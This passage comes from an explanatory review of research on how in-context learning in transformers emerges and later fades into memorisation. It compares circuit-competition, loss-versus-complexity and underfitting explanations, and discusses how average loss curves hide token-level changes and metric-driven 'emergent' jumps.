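where Δλ is the extra complexity of memorising and Δℓ is its loss advantage. With Δλ = 20 and Δℓ = 0.01, this happens at about 20,000 samples. Halving the loss advantage moves it to about 43,000, a little more than double, whereas the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues quadruples the time when α is 0.5. Their formula has the extra factor because it allows for networks using their data inefficiently. Carroll and colleagues draw only qualitative conclusions from theirs, since gradient descent is not Bayesian inference.

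The experiment used two-layer transformers trained on the regression task, with pools of one to 32,768 tasks. Networks trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up memorising. Those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 finished in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression during training and then rose.

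The team also looked for this detour without assuming either solution. They recorded all the networks' predictions on one shared set of sequences throughout training, then used a standard statistical method to find the main ways these predictions varied. The second most important of these corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression. Networks trained on few tasks went straight to memorising. The more tasks a network was trained on, the further its path bent towards ridge regression on the way.

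To estimate λ, the team made small random changes to the trained networks' weights and measured how much the loss rose. For networks that memorised, λ increased with the number of tasks. It passed the value for ridge regression near the pool size where the detour first appeared, as the theory requires. Above 32 tasks it stopped increasing, although there were more tasks to memorise. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks had only partly reached the memorising solution.

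Neither formula explains why networks trained on large pools of tasks appear to keep generalising. If memorising gives any reduction in loss, enough training should lead the network to memorise. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a gradual loss of the ability to learn as possible explanations, but reach no firm conclusion.

### Two thresholds for Markov chains

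For Markov chains, there is evidence that storage does run out. Gibson and colleagues, whose theory of the induction head's waiting time assumes an unlimited supply of chains, also trained the full two-layer transformer on limited pools. They found two thresholds, which set three courses that training can take:

| Number of chains M | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises without forming an induction head |
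| From about 94 to about 7,000 | An induction head forms, and memorising replaces it later |
| Above about 7,000 | The induction head stays |

Memorising here means recognising the training chain and using its stored transition probabilities, which takes fewer observations than counting transitions with an induction head.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit that memorises. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The attention head in the second layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the last MLP block combines the average with the current state to predict the next state. When the team took the average from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, the predictions followed the first chain's transition probabilities. The rest of the network evidently uses the average to identify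 the chain.

### The lower threshold as a race

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. At about 94 chains the two take equally long.

An early lead tends to grow. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a weighted mixture of the predictions of two circuits:

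$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training raises the weight ϑ if circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b does. The gradient that improves each circuit is proportional to its weight, so the circuit with the larger weight learns faster. It can prevent the other circuit from developing, even if the other would have made better predictions after full training.

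That explains why some of the team's 64 runs with different seeds had an early induction head and others had none. All of them used 94 chains, a number at which memorising and in-context learning develop at nearly the same speed.

Two experiments each changed the speed of one circuit. In the first, the team cut the gradient for previous-state attention to a tenth of its normal size. This slowed the formation of the induction head without changing the network's computation, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the second, they gave the last MLP block the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence. This sped up memorising, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Separate checks showed that each change affected mainly its intended circuit.

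The first experiment is easier to interpret, because the second, which tells the network which chain it is reading, also removes part of the problem the network has to solve. Slowing the induction head doesn't change the network's capacity, or the loss or program length of either solution, but it still moved the boundary. A preference for short programs therefore can't fully explain why one solution comes first. Refitting the parameters in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could account for such a shift, but the formula would not have predicted it.

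Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already proposed a race of this kind for a simpler task. Their one-layer transformer sees 100 labelled items and must give the label of a query that matches one of them. The transformer learned from the context when the training data held many more than about 10,000 different items and memorised when there were many fewer. In their model, an attention head and an MLP block contribute separately to the answer, and the attention head learns at a speed proportional to the probability that the MLP block gives the wrong label. With two labels, this probability starts at 0.5. If memorising lowers it to 0.01, the attention head learns 50 times more slowly.

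ICL faded in these networks when Nguyen and Reddy penalised large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the MLP block. Once the MLP block has memorised the items, the loss does little to maintain the attention weights, so the penalty shrinks them. This agrees with the Omniglot experiments, where penalising the MLP weights made ICL fade less.

### The upper threshold as a limit on storage

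Between the two thresholds, Gibson and colleagues measured how long the generalising phase lasts. They counted from the sudden drop in loss when the induction head forms until the training loss falls below the best value that generalising can reach, which is possible only with some memorising. This time grew steeply with the number of chains, approximately as

$$T \propto (7{,}000 - M)^{-2}$$

With 1,000 chains the distance to the threshold is 6,000, and with 6,000 chains it is 1,000. The phase should therefore last 6² = 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000.

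The exact factor is unreliable because both the threshold and the exponent come from fitting a curve, with an additional linear term, to the medians of four seeds. A second estimate of the threshold used the share of chains that a network memorised. Beyond about 256 chains, the networks memorised only some of them, and the share fell steadily as chains were added. Extending this decline to zero gives a threshold of about 5,000. If this lower figure is right, a network trained on 6,000 chains would never memorise any of them, and the factor of 36 would be meaningless.

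It is hard to tell from training runs whether there is a number of chains beyond which a network never memorises, because the loss keeps falling slowly in networks trained on many chains, and one of them might still memorise with longer training. Better evidence for such a limit comes from a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit, which cannot form an induction head. With few chains, it reached a lower training loss than generalising allows, but with enough chains it lost this advantage. When one hidden layer was removed from its last MLP block, it lost the advantage at about a tenth as many chains, while changing the depth of the first MLP block made almost no difference. The difficulty seems to lie in storing and retrieving the transition probabilities rather than in recognising the chain.

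A storage limit like this could explain why Carroll and colleagues' regression networks kept using ridge regression, but nobody has shown that it does. The thresholds for regression also vary too much between networks to depend on the task alone.

### Counting examples of each class

All these accounts describe a switch in the network as a whole, but in Bryan Chan and colleagues' model the switch happens separately for each input. The model combines an in-weight predictor with an in-context predictor and uses whichever has the lower expected error on that input.

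The error of the in-weight predictor depends on how often the network has seen that particular class. With C possible labels and n examples of the class, the best achievable excess loss is about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

With ten labels, this is 0.21 nats after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor's error stays above a certain level if the context contains wrong labels, because its softmax always gives them some weight. Stored associations therefore take over first for common classes and last for rare ones. Adding classes delays the takeover for the same reason.

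This also fits the Omniglot runs with a Zipf distribution, in which the network memorised the most common characters and still learned the others from context. Chan and colleagues note that their theory does not settle what happens when both strategies could in principle reach the same loss, as in the standard Omniglot task.

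## Generalising as an early stage of memorising

Memorising gives the lowest possible training loss on any finite pool of tasks, yet many networks generalise first. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a preference for simple solutions, and Gibson and colleagues by a race between circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026) offer a different explanation in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They studied the linear regression task of Raventós and colleagues and concluded that the generalising solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising one. A model passes close to the generalising solution on its way to memorising, and in-context learning (ICL) of new tasks fades as the model fills in the remaining detail.

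### Simple components first

Their theory is about kernel regression, a much simpler method than a transformer. A kernel K is a fixed formula that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input z by adding up its similarities to the n training inputs, each with its own weight:

$$\hat f(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} a_m\, K(z, z_m)$$

Training sets the weights aₘ but cannot change the kernel, so the method cannot learn new features of its input. It also has no attention heads that could form a circuit. In this task, each input z is a whole context, consisting of L examples with their targets, followed by a query.

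The function the model has to learn is a sum of components, some of which need far more data than others. Each component has an eigenvalue λ, which depends on the kernel and the data. The model has learned a share of about λ/(λ + ζ) of each component, where ζ shrinks as the training set grows. If two components have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the model has learned 91 per cent of the first and 9 per cent of the second when ζ is 0.1. When ζ has dropped to 0.001, it has learned 99.9 per cent of the first and 91 per cent of the second.

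For many common kernels, low-degree components have the largest eigenvalues. The degree of a term is the number of input quantities it multiplies together. Turnbull and Simon have not proved this ordering for the regression task in general, but their predictions agreed well with the eigenvalues they measured for four kernels.

### What the degree-three part can do

A task is again a list of weights w, with each target equal to w · x plus noise. At degree one, the model can only multiply the query by fixed weights, and the best fixed weights are the average of the training tasks. Degree two contributes nothing, for reasons of symmetry. At degree three, the most important term is

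$$\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\, x_i\Bigr)\cdot x_{\text{query}}$$

which multiplies a target, an input and the query. Each target yᵢ is roughly w · xᵢ, so the sum in brackets is roughly proportional to w. The term thus estimates the task from the examples, whatever the task is. Ridge regression, the generalising solution, does nearly the same but also corrects for the particular inputs in the context.

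An example with a single weight shows why training on very few tasks can produce such a term. Suppose the pool holds only the tasks −1 and 1, each context has 20 examples, and the noise variance is 0.25. The memorising solution is then practically a step function, which gives −1 when the sum of the yᵢxᵢ is negative and 1 when it is positive. Its degree-three part is the straight line that best fits this step on the training data. The slope of the line depends only on the mean and variance of the pool, so a huge pool of normally distributed tasks with mean 0 and variance 1 would give the same line.

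The estimates for a typical context are as follows:

| True weight | Memorising, cut off at degree three | Ridge regression | Full memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the pool) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (new) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 2 (new) | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

Going from the straight line to the step improves the answer for the familiar task from 0.90 to 1.00, which lowers the training loss, but it ruins the answers for the new tasks.

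The match with ridge regression is only approximate, especially in short contexts. If we ignore the noise, the degree-three part recovers on average a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true task, where L is the number of examples in the context and d is the number of weights in a task. This fraction is 96 per cent with three weights and 96 examples, but only 64 per cent with eight weights and 16 examples.

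### Cumulants and the pull towards the training tasks

The terms beyond degree three depend on finer statistics of the pool, called cumulants. Each cumulant describes one aspect of a distribution's shape and leaves out what the lower ones cover. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth roughly measures how heavy its tails are. If the mean is zero, the fourth cumulant is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance. For the pool of −1 and 1, that is 1 − 3 = −2. For a normal distribution it is zero, like every other cumulant beyond the second.

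In the regression task, the kth cumulant first has its full effect at degree 2k − 1, so the mean does at degree one, the variance at degree three and the third cumulant at degree five. From degree five on, these terms pull the model's estimate towards the nearest training task.

Turnbull and Simon also compared the two solutions without cutting anything off. They replaced the pool in the formula for the memorising solution with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance (the equivalent of variance for several weights). The formula then becomes ridge regression with that mean and covariance. The two solutions therefore differ only because a finite pool is never perfectly normal and its mean and covariance are slightly off from the true values. Both deviations shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the pool roughly halves them. Turnbull and Simon use this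 to explain the effect of task diversity.

### Three phases, without learned features

The theory predicts three phases as the number of training samples grows:

| Phase | What the model has learned | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average training task | High |
| 2 | The degree-three part, which estimates any task | Falls to its minimum |
| 3 | Higher degrees, which identify the training tasks | Rises to that of the memorising solution |

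The error on the training tasks falls throughout. Turnbull and Simon calculated these curves for a pool of 16 tasks and up to a trillion samples. Their kernel experiments matched the curves closely but stopped at 50,000 samples, before the third phase, because exact kernel regression needs too much memory.

They used random-feature networks to reach the third phase. These networks have two layers, but the first is random and frozen, so training changes only the output weights. With eight training tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest after the network had learned the degree-three term. It rose after about 10 million samples, as the network learned the degree-five terms. ICL thus appeared and faded in a network that couldn't learn features or form circuits.

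However, Turnbull and Simon designed the kernel's features for this task. Its predictions were always proportional to the query and most of the useless terms were absent, which greatly reduced the data needed. They expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way with enough samples, but they have not shown it.

Another run used four tasks with three weights each, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that their mean was exactly zero and their covariance was the same in every direction. With 96 examples per context, the network predicted almost perfectly on new tasks and had not begun to memorise after nearly a billion samples. According to the theory it eventually will, because four points are far from a normal distribution. This was a single run, and the long contexts helped by making the degree-three part more accurate and the memorising terms smaller. Even so, four tasks are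 far fewer than the thousands that transformers seemed to need.

The random-feature networks also reproduced the usual effect of task diversity. They stayed close to the memorising solution with up to about four tasks, and came steadily closer to ridge regression as the number of tasks rose to about 64. But Turnbull and Simon stopped most of these runs as soon as the network had learned the degree-three part, when it had seen at most a hundredth of the samples needed to learn the degree-five part. The runs therefore can't show whether a large pool of tasks prevents memorising or only postpones it.

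### Transformers trained on 256 tasks

Transformers do learn features, so the theory need not apply to them. Turnbull and Simon tested one of its predictions on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks with eight weights. All the pools had a mean of zero and the same covariance, but their higher cumulants differed:

- One pool consisted of ordinary random draws.
- One contained each task together with its mirror image, which makes all odd cumulants zero, and had its fourth cumulant reduced to 30 per cent of its starting value.
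- One had the same mirrored structure but almost no fourth cumulant.

All three transformers first approached ridge regression. The one with the ordinary pool began to memorise first, followed by the one with the reduced fourth cumulant. The transformer with almost no fourth cumulant kept generalising until the end of the run.

Comparing the two mirrored pools with each other is better than comparing either with the ordinary pool, because the mirrored pools also lack a third cumulant. Mirroring should, if anything, have made memorising easier, because a network needs to store only 128 tasks and a sign. The result is good evidence that the shape of the pool affects when memorising begins.

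It is weaker evidence about how long generalising can last. Each transformer was trained on about 19 million sequences, compared with 128 million in the standard runs of Raventós and colleagues. The theory predicts that cumulants beyond the fourth will eventually lead to memorising.

All of this concerns linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe that generalising is a low-degree stage of memorising in other kinds of ICL too, but they leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to later work.

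### Which explanation fits which observation

The fade now has three explanations. The first is that circuits compete. The second is that the lower loss of memorising gradually outweighs its complexity. The third is that generalising is a form of underfitting, meaning the model has not yet fitted its training data as closely as it could.

| Observation | Competing circuits | Loss against complexity | Underfitting |
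|---|---|---|---|
| ICL appears suddenly | Explained: two heads need each other | Not covered | Not covered |
| More tasks delay the fade | Explained: memorising forms more slowly | Explained, with fitted times | Explained: smaller cumulants |
| Slowing one attention pattern changes which solution comes first | Explained | Only after refitting | Not covered |
| ICL fades in networks that can't form circuits | Not explained | Compatible | Explained |
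| Removing the fourth cumulant delays the fade | Not covered | Not explained by program length | Explained |
| Exact copies of the query preserve ICL in Omniglot | Explained: matching is as reliable as memory | Explained: no gain in loss | Not covered |

The explanations are partly compatible because they describe different things. A low-degree function is one kind of simple function, and a circuit is the way a transformer computes a function. The same circuit can also both memorise and generalise. The stripped-down memorising circuit of Gibson and colleagues generalised when there were very many chains, provided the vector that sums up the sequence had at least about 100 entries, enough to hold every transition probability. A change from generalising to memorising therefore doesn't prove that one circuit has replaced another.

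The explanations differ on what happens to the generalising solution. If it is an early stage of memorising, training adds terms to it and leaves it in place. Some evidence from regression fits this, since removing memorised information from a network's weights recovered roughly half of its lost performance on new tasks. In the small Omniglot network, however, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token, and without that attention the network can't follow reassigned labels at all. It is also hard to see how a rough version of a stored table of characters and labels could copy new labels from the context. Underfitting is therefore a convincing explanation for regression, but competition between circuits explains Omniglot better.

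### Permanent or only postponed

The explanations also differ on large task pools. Raventós and colleagues concluded that enough tasks permanently change the course of training, though they considered underfitting as an alternative explanation. In their small model, networks with more than about 1,000 tasks were still approaching ridge regression when, going by the trend from smaller pools, they should already have turned back towards memorising. Networks above the threshold had learning curves much like those of a network that gets a new task in every sequence, and they ended up in the same region of low loss as that network. High loss barriers separated that network from those trained on fewer than about 8,000 tasks.

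Wurgaft and colleagues object that this analysis looked only at the distance to the generalising solution. They used a relative distance instead:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{gen}} - d_{\text{mem}}}{D}\right)$$

where d_gen and d_mem are the network's distances to the two solutions and D is the distance between them. It is 0 for a network that generalises perfectly and 1 for one that memorises perfectly. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, networks approached both solutions at once but approached memorising faster, so the relative distance kept rising. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation and expect such networks to memorise eventually.

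The relative distance does not settle whether generalising is an early stage of memorising, because it can rise while a network is still getting closer to generalising. Suppose D is 10, d_gen falls from 6 to 4 and d_mem falls from 9 to 6. The relative distance rises from 0.35 to 0.40, although the network is approaching generalising and remains closer to it than to memorising. This rise does not show that the network will later move away from generalising. Many of their networks also stopped short of full memorisation. The task pools were far smaller than the 16,384 to 32,768 tasks at the disputed threshold, and the targets had an eighth of the noise.

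Under the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, generalising can last in practice if the pool is so dense that memorising has almost no advantage in loss. This can't be what happens at the threshold, where, as Raventós and colleagues point out, the memorising solution is still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. If the formula holds there, the networks should memorise, however long it takes.

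Turnbull and Simon also expect memorising to take over eventually, but a kernel has, in effect, unlimited room to store tasks, whereas a transformer's room is limited. The upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues estimated for Markov chains probably reflects this limit. In their simplified circuit, the limit rose roughly exponentially with the length of the vector that identifies the chain, until the vector had about 100 entries.

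Both sides could therefore be right. The fade may only be delayed in networks that have room to memorise, and may never happen in those that don't. This is the most plausible reading for Markov chains. It is less certain for regression, because widening the larger model of Raventós and colleagues did not move the threshold, although one would expect it to if storage were the limit.

### The number of tasks or their statistics

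Turnbull and Simon argue that generalising depends on how close the task pool is to a normal distribution, and that the number of tasks matters only because larger pools are usually closer. Their results with transformers support the first claim. Two other studies also find that the number of tasks is an incomplete measure.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how much of the space of linear tasks the training data covered. The training tasks pointed within a certain angle of a central direction, and the test tasks pointed nearly opposite to it. Transformers solved the test tasks once the angle reached about 120 degrees, regardless of how many weights a task had. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks come from, and shows that enough of it lets a model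 solve tasks that its training distribution could never produce.

Closeness to a normal distribution may be too narrow a criterion. Raventós and colleagues also drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and a fourth cumulant well above zero. With enough tasks, transformers learned the best solution for that distribution, which is not ridge regression. Those networks must have learned more than the mean and covariance without going on to memorise their pool. A better criterion may be how closely the pool's statistics match those of the distribution it came from.

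### Experiments that would decide it

Training networks on larger and larger pools and measuring how long they generalise before memorising could help distinguish the explanations. If storage limits how large a pool a network can memorise, this time should grow without bound as the pool nears the limit. Under the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, it stays finite as long as memorising has any advantage in loss. Repeating the runs with larger networks would also test the storage explanation, because their limit should be higher.

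A more direct test would start from a network that has memorised a small pool and gradually add tasks until the pool is above the threshold. If the network can still memorise the larger pool, it has enough capacity, and networks that generalise on such pools are either slow to memorise or stuck. If it goes back to generalising, the threshold is real for a network of that size.

To separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of their statistics, researchers would have to vary each while holding the other fixed. They could train one network on 256 tasks and another on 4,096 tasks with the same cumulants up to the sixth. Both networks should begin to memorise at about the same time if only the statistics matter, but the network with more tasks should take longer if storage matters too.

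Some of the simpler models that theorists can solve exactly can't replace this experiment. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) analyses a model in which every training sequence has its own task, so the number of tasks can't change without changing the amount of data. The model also uses linear attention, which can't express the memorising solution, as Turnbull and Simon note.

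## What an average loss leaves out

The training loss keeps falling while in-context learning (ICL) disappears, whichever explanation of the fade is right. The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so an ability can come or go without noticeably changing it. Invented numbers make this easiest to see.

### A small share of the tokens

Suppose a model can predict 2 per cent of the tokens in its training text well only by using examples from the context. Without ICL, its loss on these tokens is 5 nats, and with ICL it is 1 nat. Acquiring the ability makes the correct token about 55 times as probable in these places, but it lowers the average loss by only

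$$0.02 \times (5 - 1) = 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

Losing the ability raises the average loss by the same 0.08 nats, but a small improvement elsewhere can hide this increase. If the loss on the other 98 per cent of tokens falls by 0.1 nats over the same period, the average changes by 0.08 − 0.098 = −0.018 nats, so it still falls even though the model has lost ICL completely.

Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the loss curve when induction heads formed, the only stretch of training in which the curve got steeper instead of flatter. This was an exception, because better copying helps with so many tokens. They point out that many behaviours people find interesting, such as the emergence of arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

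### Two strategies with the same loss

A researcher who knew which 2 per cent of tokens to look at could measure their loss separately, but this would not distinguish between two strategies that predict those tokens equally well.

In Bryan Chan and colleagues' formula, a network mixes an in-weight predictor g, with weight α, and an in-context predictor h, with weight 1 − α. Suppose both give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every training sequence. The mixture then gives it

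$$\alpha \times 0.99 + (1-\alpha) \times 0.99 = 0.99$$

whatever α is. The loss is 0.010 nats for a network that relies entirely on the context, for one that relies entirely on its weights, and for every mixture in between. Measuring the loss more precisely, or on more sequences of the same kind, can't reveal α because the loss doesn't depend on it. Only sequences on which g and h disagree can, such as those with reassigned labels.

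### Loss that remains at 100 per cent accuracy

If the two strategies had exactly the same loss on the training data, minimising the loss would not favour one over the other. A small difference in confidence, such as giving the correct label a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.99, is enough to favour the more confident strategy, even when accuracy is 100 per cent.

Such differences affect training because the slope of the cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero. If p is the probability of the correct label, raising that label's score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. The rate is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.01 when p is 0.99, which is small but can act over millions of steps.

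In the following illustration, the in-weight predictor has a confidence of 0.999 and the in-context predictor has a confidence of 0.99. In the flipped sequences, theta appears in the context with lambda's label, which counts as correct.

| Weight α on stored associations | Training accuracy | Training loss | Accuracy with flipped labels | Loss with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0101 | 100% | 0.01 |
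| 0.25 | 100% | 0.0078 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.0055 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.0033 | 0% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0010 | 0% | 14.3 |

Every step towards memorising lowers the training loss a little, so training favours the switch from in-context learning. Training accuracy doesn't change, and the training loss falls by only 0.009 nats in total.

A lower training loss can accompany less ICL. Singh and colleagues found that ICL persisted when they penalised large weights and faded when they didn't. The training loss levelled off at a higher value in the runs with the penalty, but the comparison isn't exact because the loss they plotted includes the penalty.

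### Loss by position and by token

Breaking the loss down by token position recovers some of the detail that the average leaves out. Olsson and colleagues looked at how quickly the loss falls from one position to the next. Before induction heads formed, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token. After they formed, it kept improving further into the text.

Their ICL score reduces this to one number, the difference in loss between two positions, which can stay the same even when the model's predictions change a great deal. Suppose the loss at the 50th token falls from 4.0 to 3.0 nats during training, and the loss at the 500th from 3.6 to 2.6. The difference is 0.4 nats both times. Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanisms behind a constant score may change, since gaining a further 0.4 nats is probably harder when the earlier tokens are already easier to predict. Breaking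 the loss down by position also can't distinguish ICL from the hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning, because both benefit from the context.

They also recorded the loss on each of 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at every checkpoint. They then used a standard statistical method to find the two directions in which these lists of losses varied most. Plotted along these directions, training follows a path that turns sharply while the induction heads are forming. One-layer models, which don't form induction heads, show no such turn.

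### Abrupt changes inside smooth curves

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, took the breakdown by token much further. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and followed the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation set. Each token was a particular word or word piece in a particular context. Its loss typically stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. They described each curve with an S-shaped function:

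$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i (t-\tau_i)}}\right]$$

Here t is the training step, τᵢ is the time of the drop, Δᵢ is its size, λᵢ is its steepness and ℓᵢ^post is the loss after it. When they lined up the curves by the time of the drop, the drops had much the same shape, but they came at different times. The loss dropped early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, roughly following a power law.

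The average loss is smooth because the drops happen at different times. If the loss on each of 1,000 tokens drops by 4 nats, one after another, each drop lowers the average by only 0.004 nats. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the slope of the total loss quite closely from the distribution of drop times and a single typical drop. This also worked when they varied the amount of data or the model size, in more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

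They then used the measured times to choose training data. In a smaller model, they increased the share of texts with many tokens whose loss was due to drop between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster. This is better evidence that the measured times are right than that the drops are abrupt, since such texts would probably help even if each token improved gradually. The function also allows only one main change per token, so it would miss a token that improved and later got worse.

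However, a single fitted change can be a rise in loss, which Wang and colleagues allowed for because some tokens seem to be forgotten. A rise on one token cancels an equal fall on another, so the average loss can stay flat, as if nothing were changing, while the model gains one ability and loses another.

Even the loss on a single token can combine several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each example's loss a second time, by direction in the space of the weights. Between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on example x is approximately

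$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_{b} \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

where θ stands for all the weights and b for one direction. Each term multiplies the slope of the loss in that direction by the distance the weights moved in it. The full method, called POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It then groups the examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

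POLCA was tested on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as hundreds and thousands, but not by whether they needed a carried 1. In the best of these groups, only 51 per cent of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best group that POLCA found. About a third of POLCA's groups also showed a sudden change after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. The 97 per cent figure somewhat overstates POLCA's performance because it is the maximum over many groups, but one of the two most important directions alone gave a group with 90 per cent.

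In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the loss along one direction in the weights fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that were items in a list, or the other way round. Averaging the loss over both groups would hide most of this change.

The way Kangaslahti and colleagues used POLCA is not suited to finding a fading ability, because they discarded every example whose loss rose overall along the direction being studied. A search for lost abilities would have to start with those examples. In the addition task, discarding them removed almost half of the digits for a typical direction. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, which is why they applied it only to small models.

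Some of the changes behind a smooth loss curve are also gradual. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked how language models represent numbers internally and found that periodic patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, strengthened smoothly from the start of training. By contrast, when a model was trained only to add three-digit numbers, test accuracy jumped with one random seed and stayed at chance with another.

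Splitting the loss by token or by kind of example reveals changes on rare tokens that the average hides. But it can distinguish two strategies that perform equally well on average only if the training data contain examples on which they differ. In the task that Musat and colleagues studied, common tokens sometimes had an unusual partner, and the loss on those cases alone would show whether the network was using the context. In the Omniglot runs where ICL faded, every character always kept its usual label, so no subset of the training sequences could distinguish the strategies.

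### When the total loss is informative

The total loss can reveal memorising if researchers know the best loss that a generalising predictor can reach. For example, suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. A generalising predictor starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, so after seeing one toss it gives the same side a probability of 2/3 on the next. The second toss matches the first 82 per cent of the time, so this predictor's average loss on the second toss is 0.53 nats. A predictor that has memorised the two coins gives the same side a probability of 0.82, and its average loss is 0.47 nats.

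A network with a loss of 0.50 on the second toss must have learned something about these particular coins. Learning that they are strongly biased would be enough, so the network need not have memorised each one.

Gibson and colleagues could use this reasoning because they had generated their Markov chains themselves. With an intermediate number of chains, the training loss dropped abruptly to that of the best generalising predictor, stayed near it, and then fell towards that of the memorising predictor. With few chains, the loss briefly flattened near that of a cruder memorising strategy, which identifies the chain from how often each state occurs.

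A loss at the expected level doesn't prove which strategy a network uses, since a network that has only partly memorised the training chains could have the same loss. Gibson and colleagues therefore also compared the network's full predictions with those of each strategy, on both training chains and new ones, and checked the attention patterns. A loss below the generalising level doesn't prove that ICL has gone either, because a network could recognise training chains and still estimate new ones from scratch. Testing for ICL therefore requires measuring the loss on new chains.

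In Omniglot the comparison reveals little, because both strategies can bring the loss close to zero. For ordinary text, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach without memorising, but researchers can compare a model's loss with that of simple predictors. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) used a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before, and tracked a profile that fully trained language models share. Pythia-410M did not show this profile until its loss fell below the bigram model's 2.51 bits per character. By step 8,000 of 143,000 the profile was almost complete, but the loss kept falling.

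The bigram level is not a strict limit, because the researchers fitted their bigram model to just 440 passages. A network trained on far more text might beat it using only pairs of tokens. The result also comes from a single run and 60 test passages.

### Jumps that come from the metric

In 2022 a related argument began over whether sudden gains in ability are real, though it mostly concerned differences between small and large models rather than changes during one training run. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Google's LaMDA models scored close to chance up to about 27 billion parameters, and then the scores jumped. The cross-entropy loss on the correct answers was already improving in the smaller models.

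Part of that improvement came without progress towards the right answer. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the incorrect options as well as the correct one because, according to Wei and colleagues, larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model answers two questions with two options each, and gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. Its average loss is 2.31 nats. A larger model that gives the correct options 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.71 nats, yet both models get one question right and one wrong. Accuracy on the real tasks rose only at the scale where the losses for the correct and incorrect options began to diverge. Even the loss on a specific task can therefore fall without any improvement in the ability the task is meant to test.

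Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then accuracy is about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. For an answer of five tokens:

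| Probability per token | Whole answer correct | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's sudden success at arithmetic became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified by hand in BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, which both give an answer either full credit or none. Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities, and the jumps they had selected disappeared.

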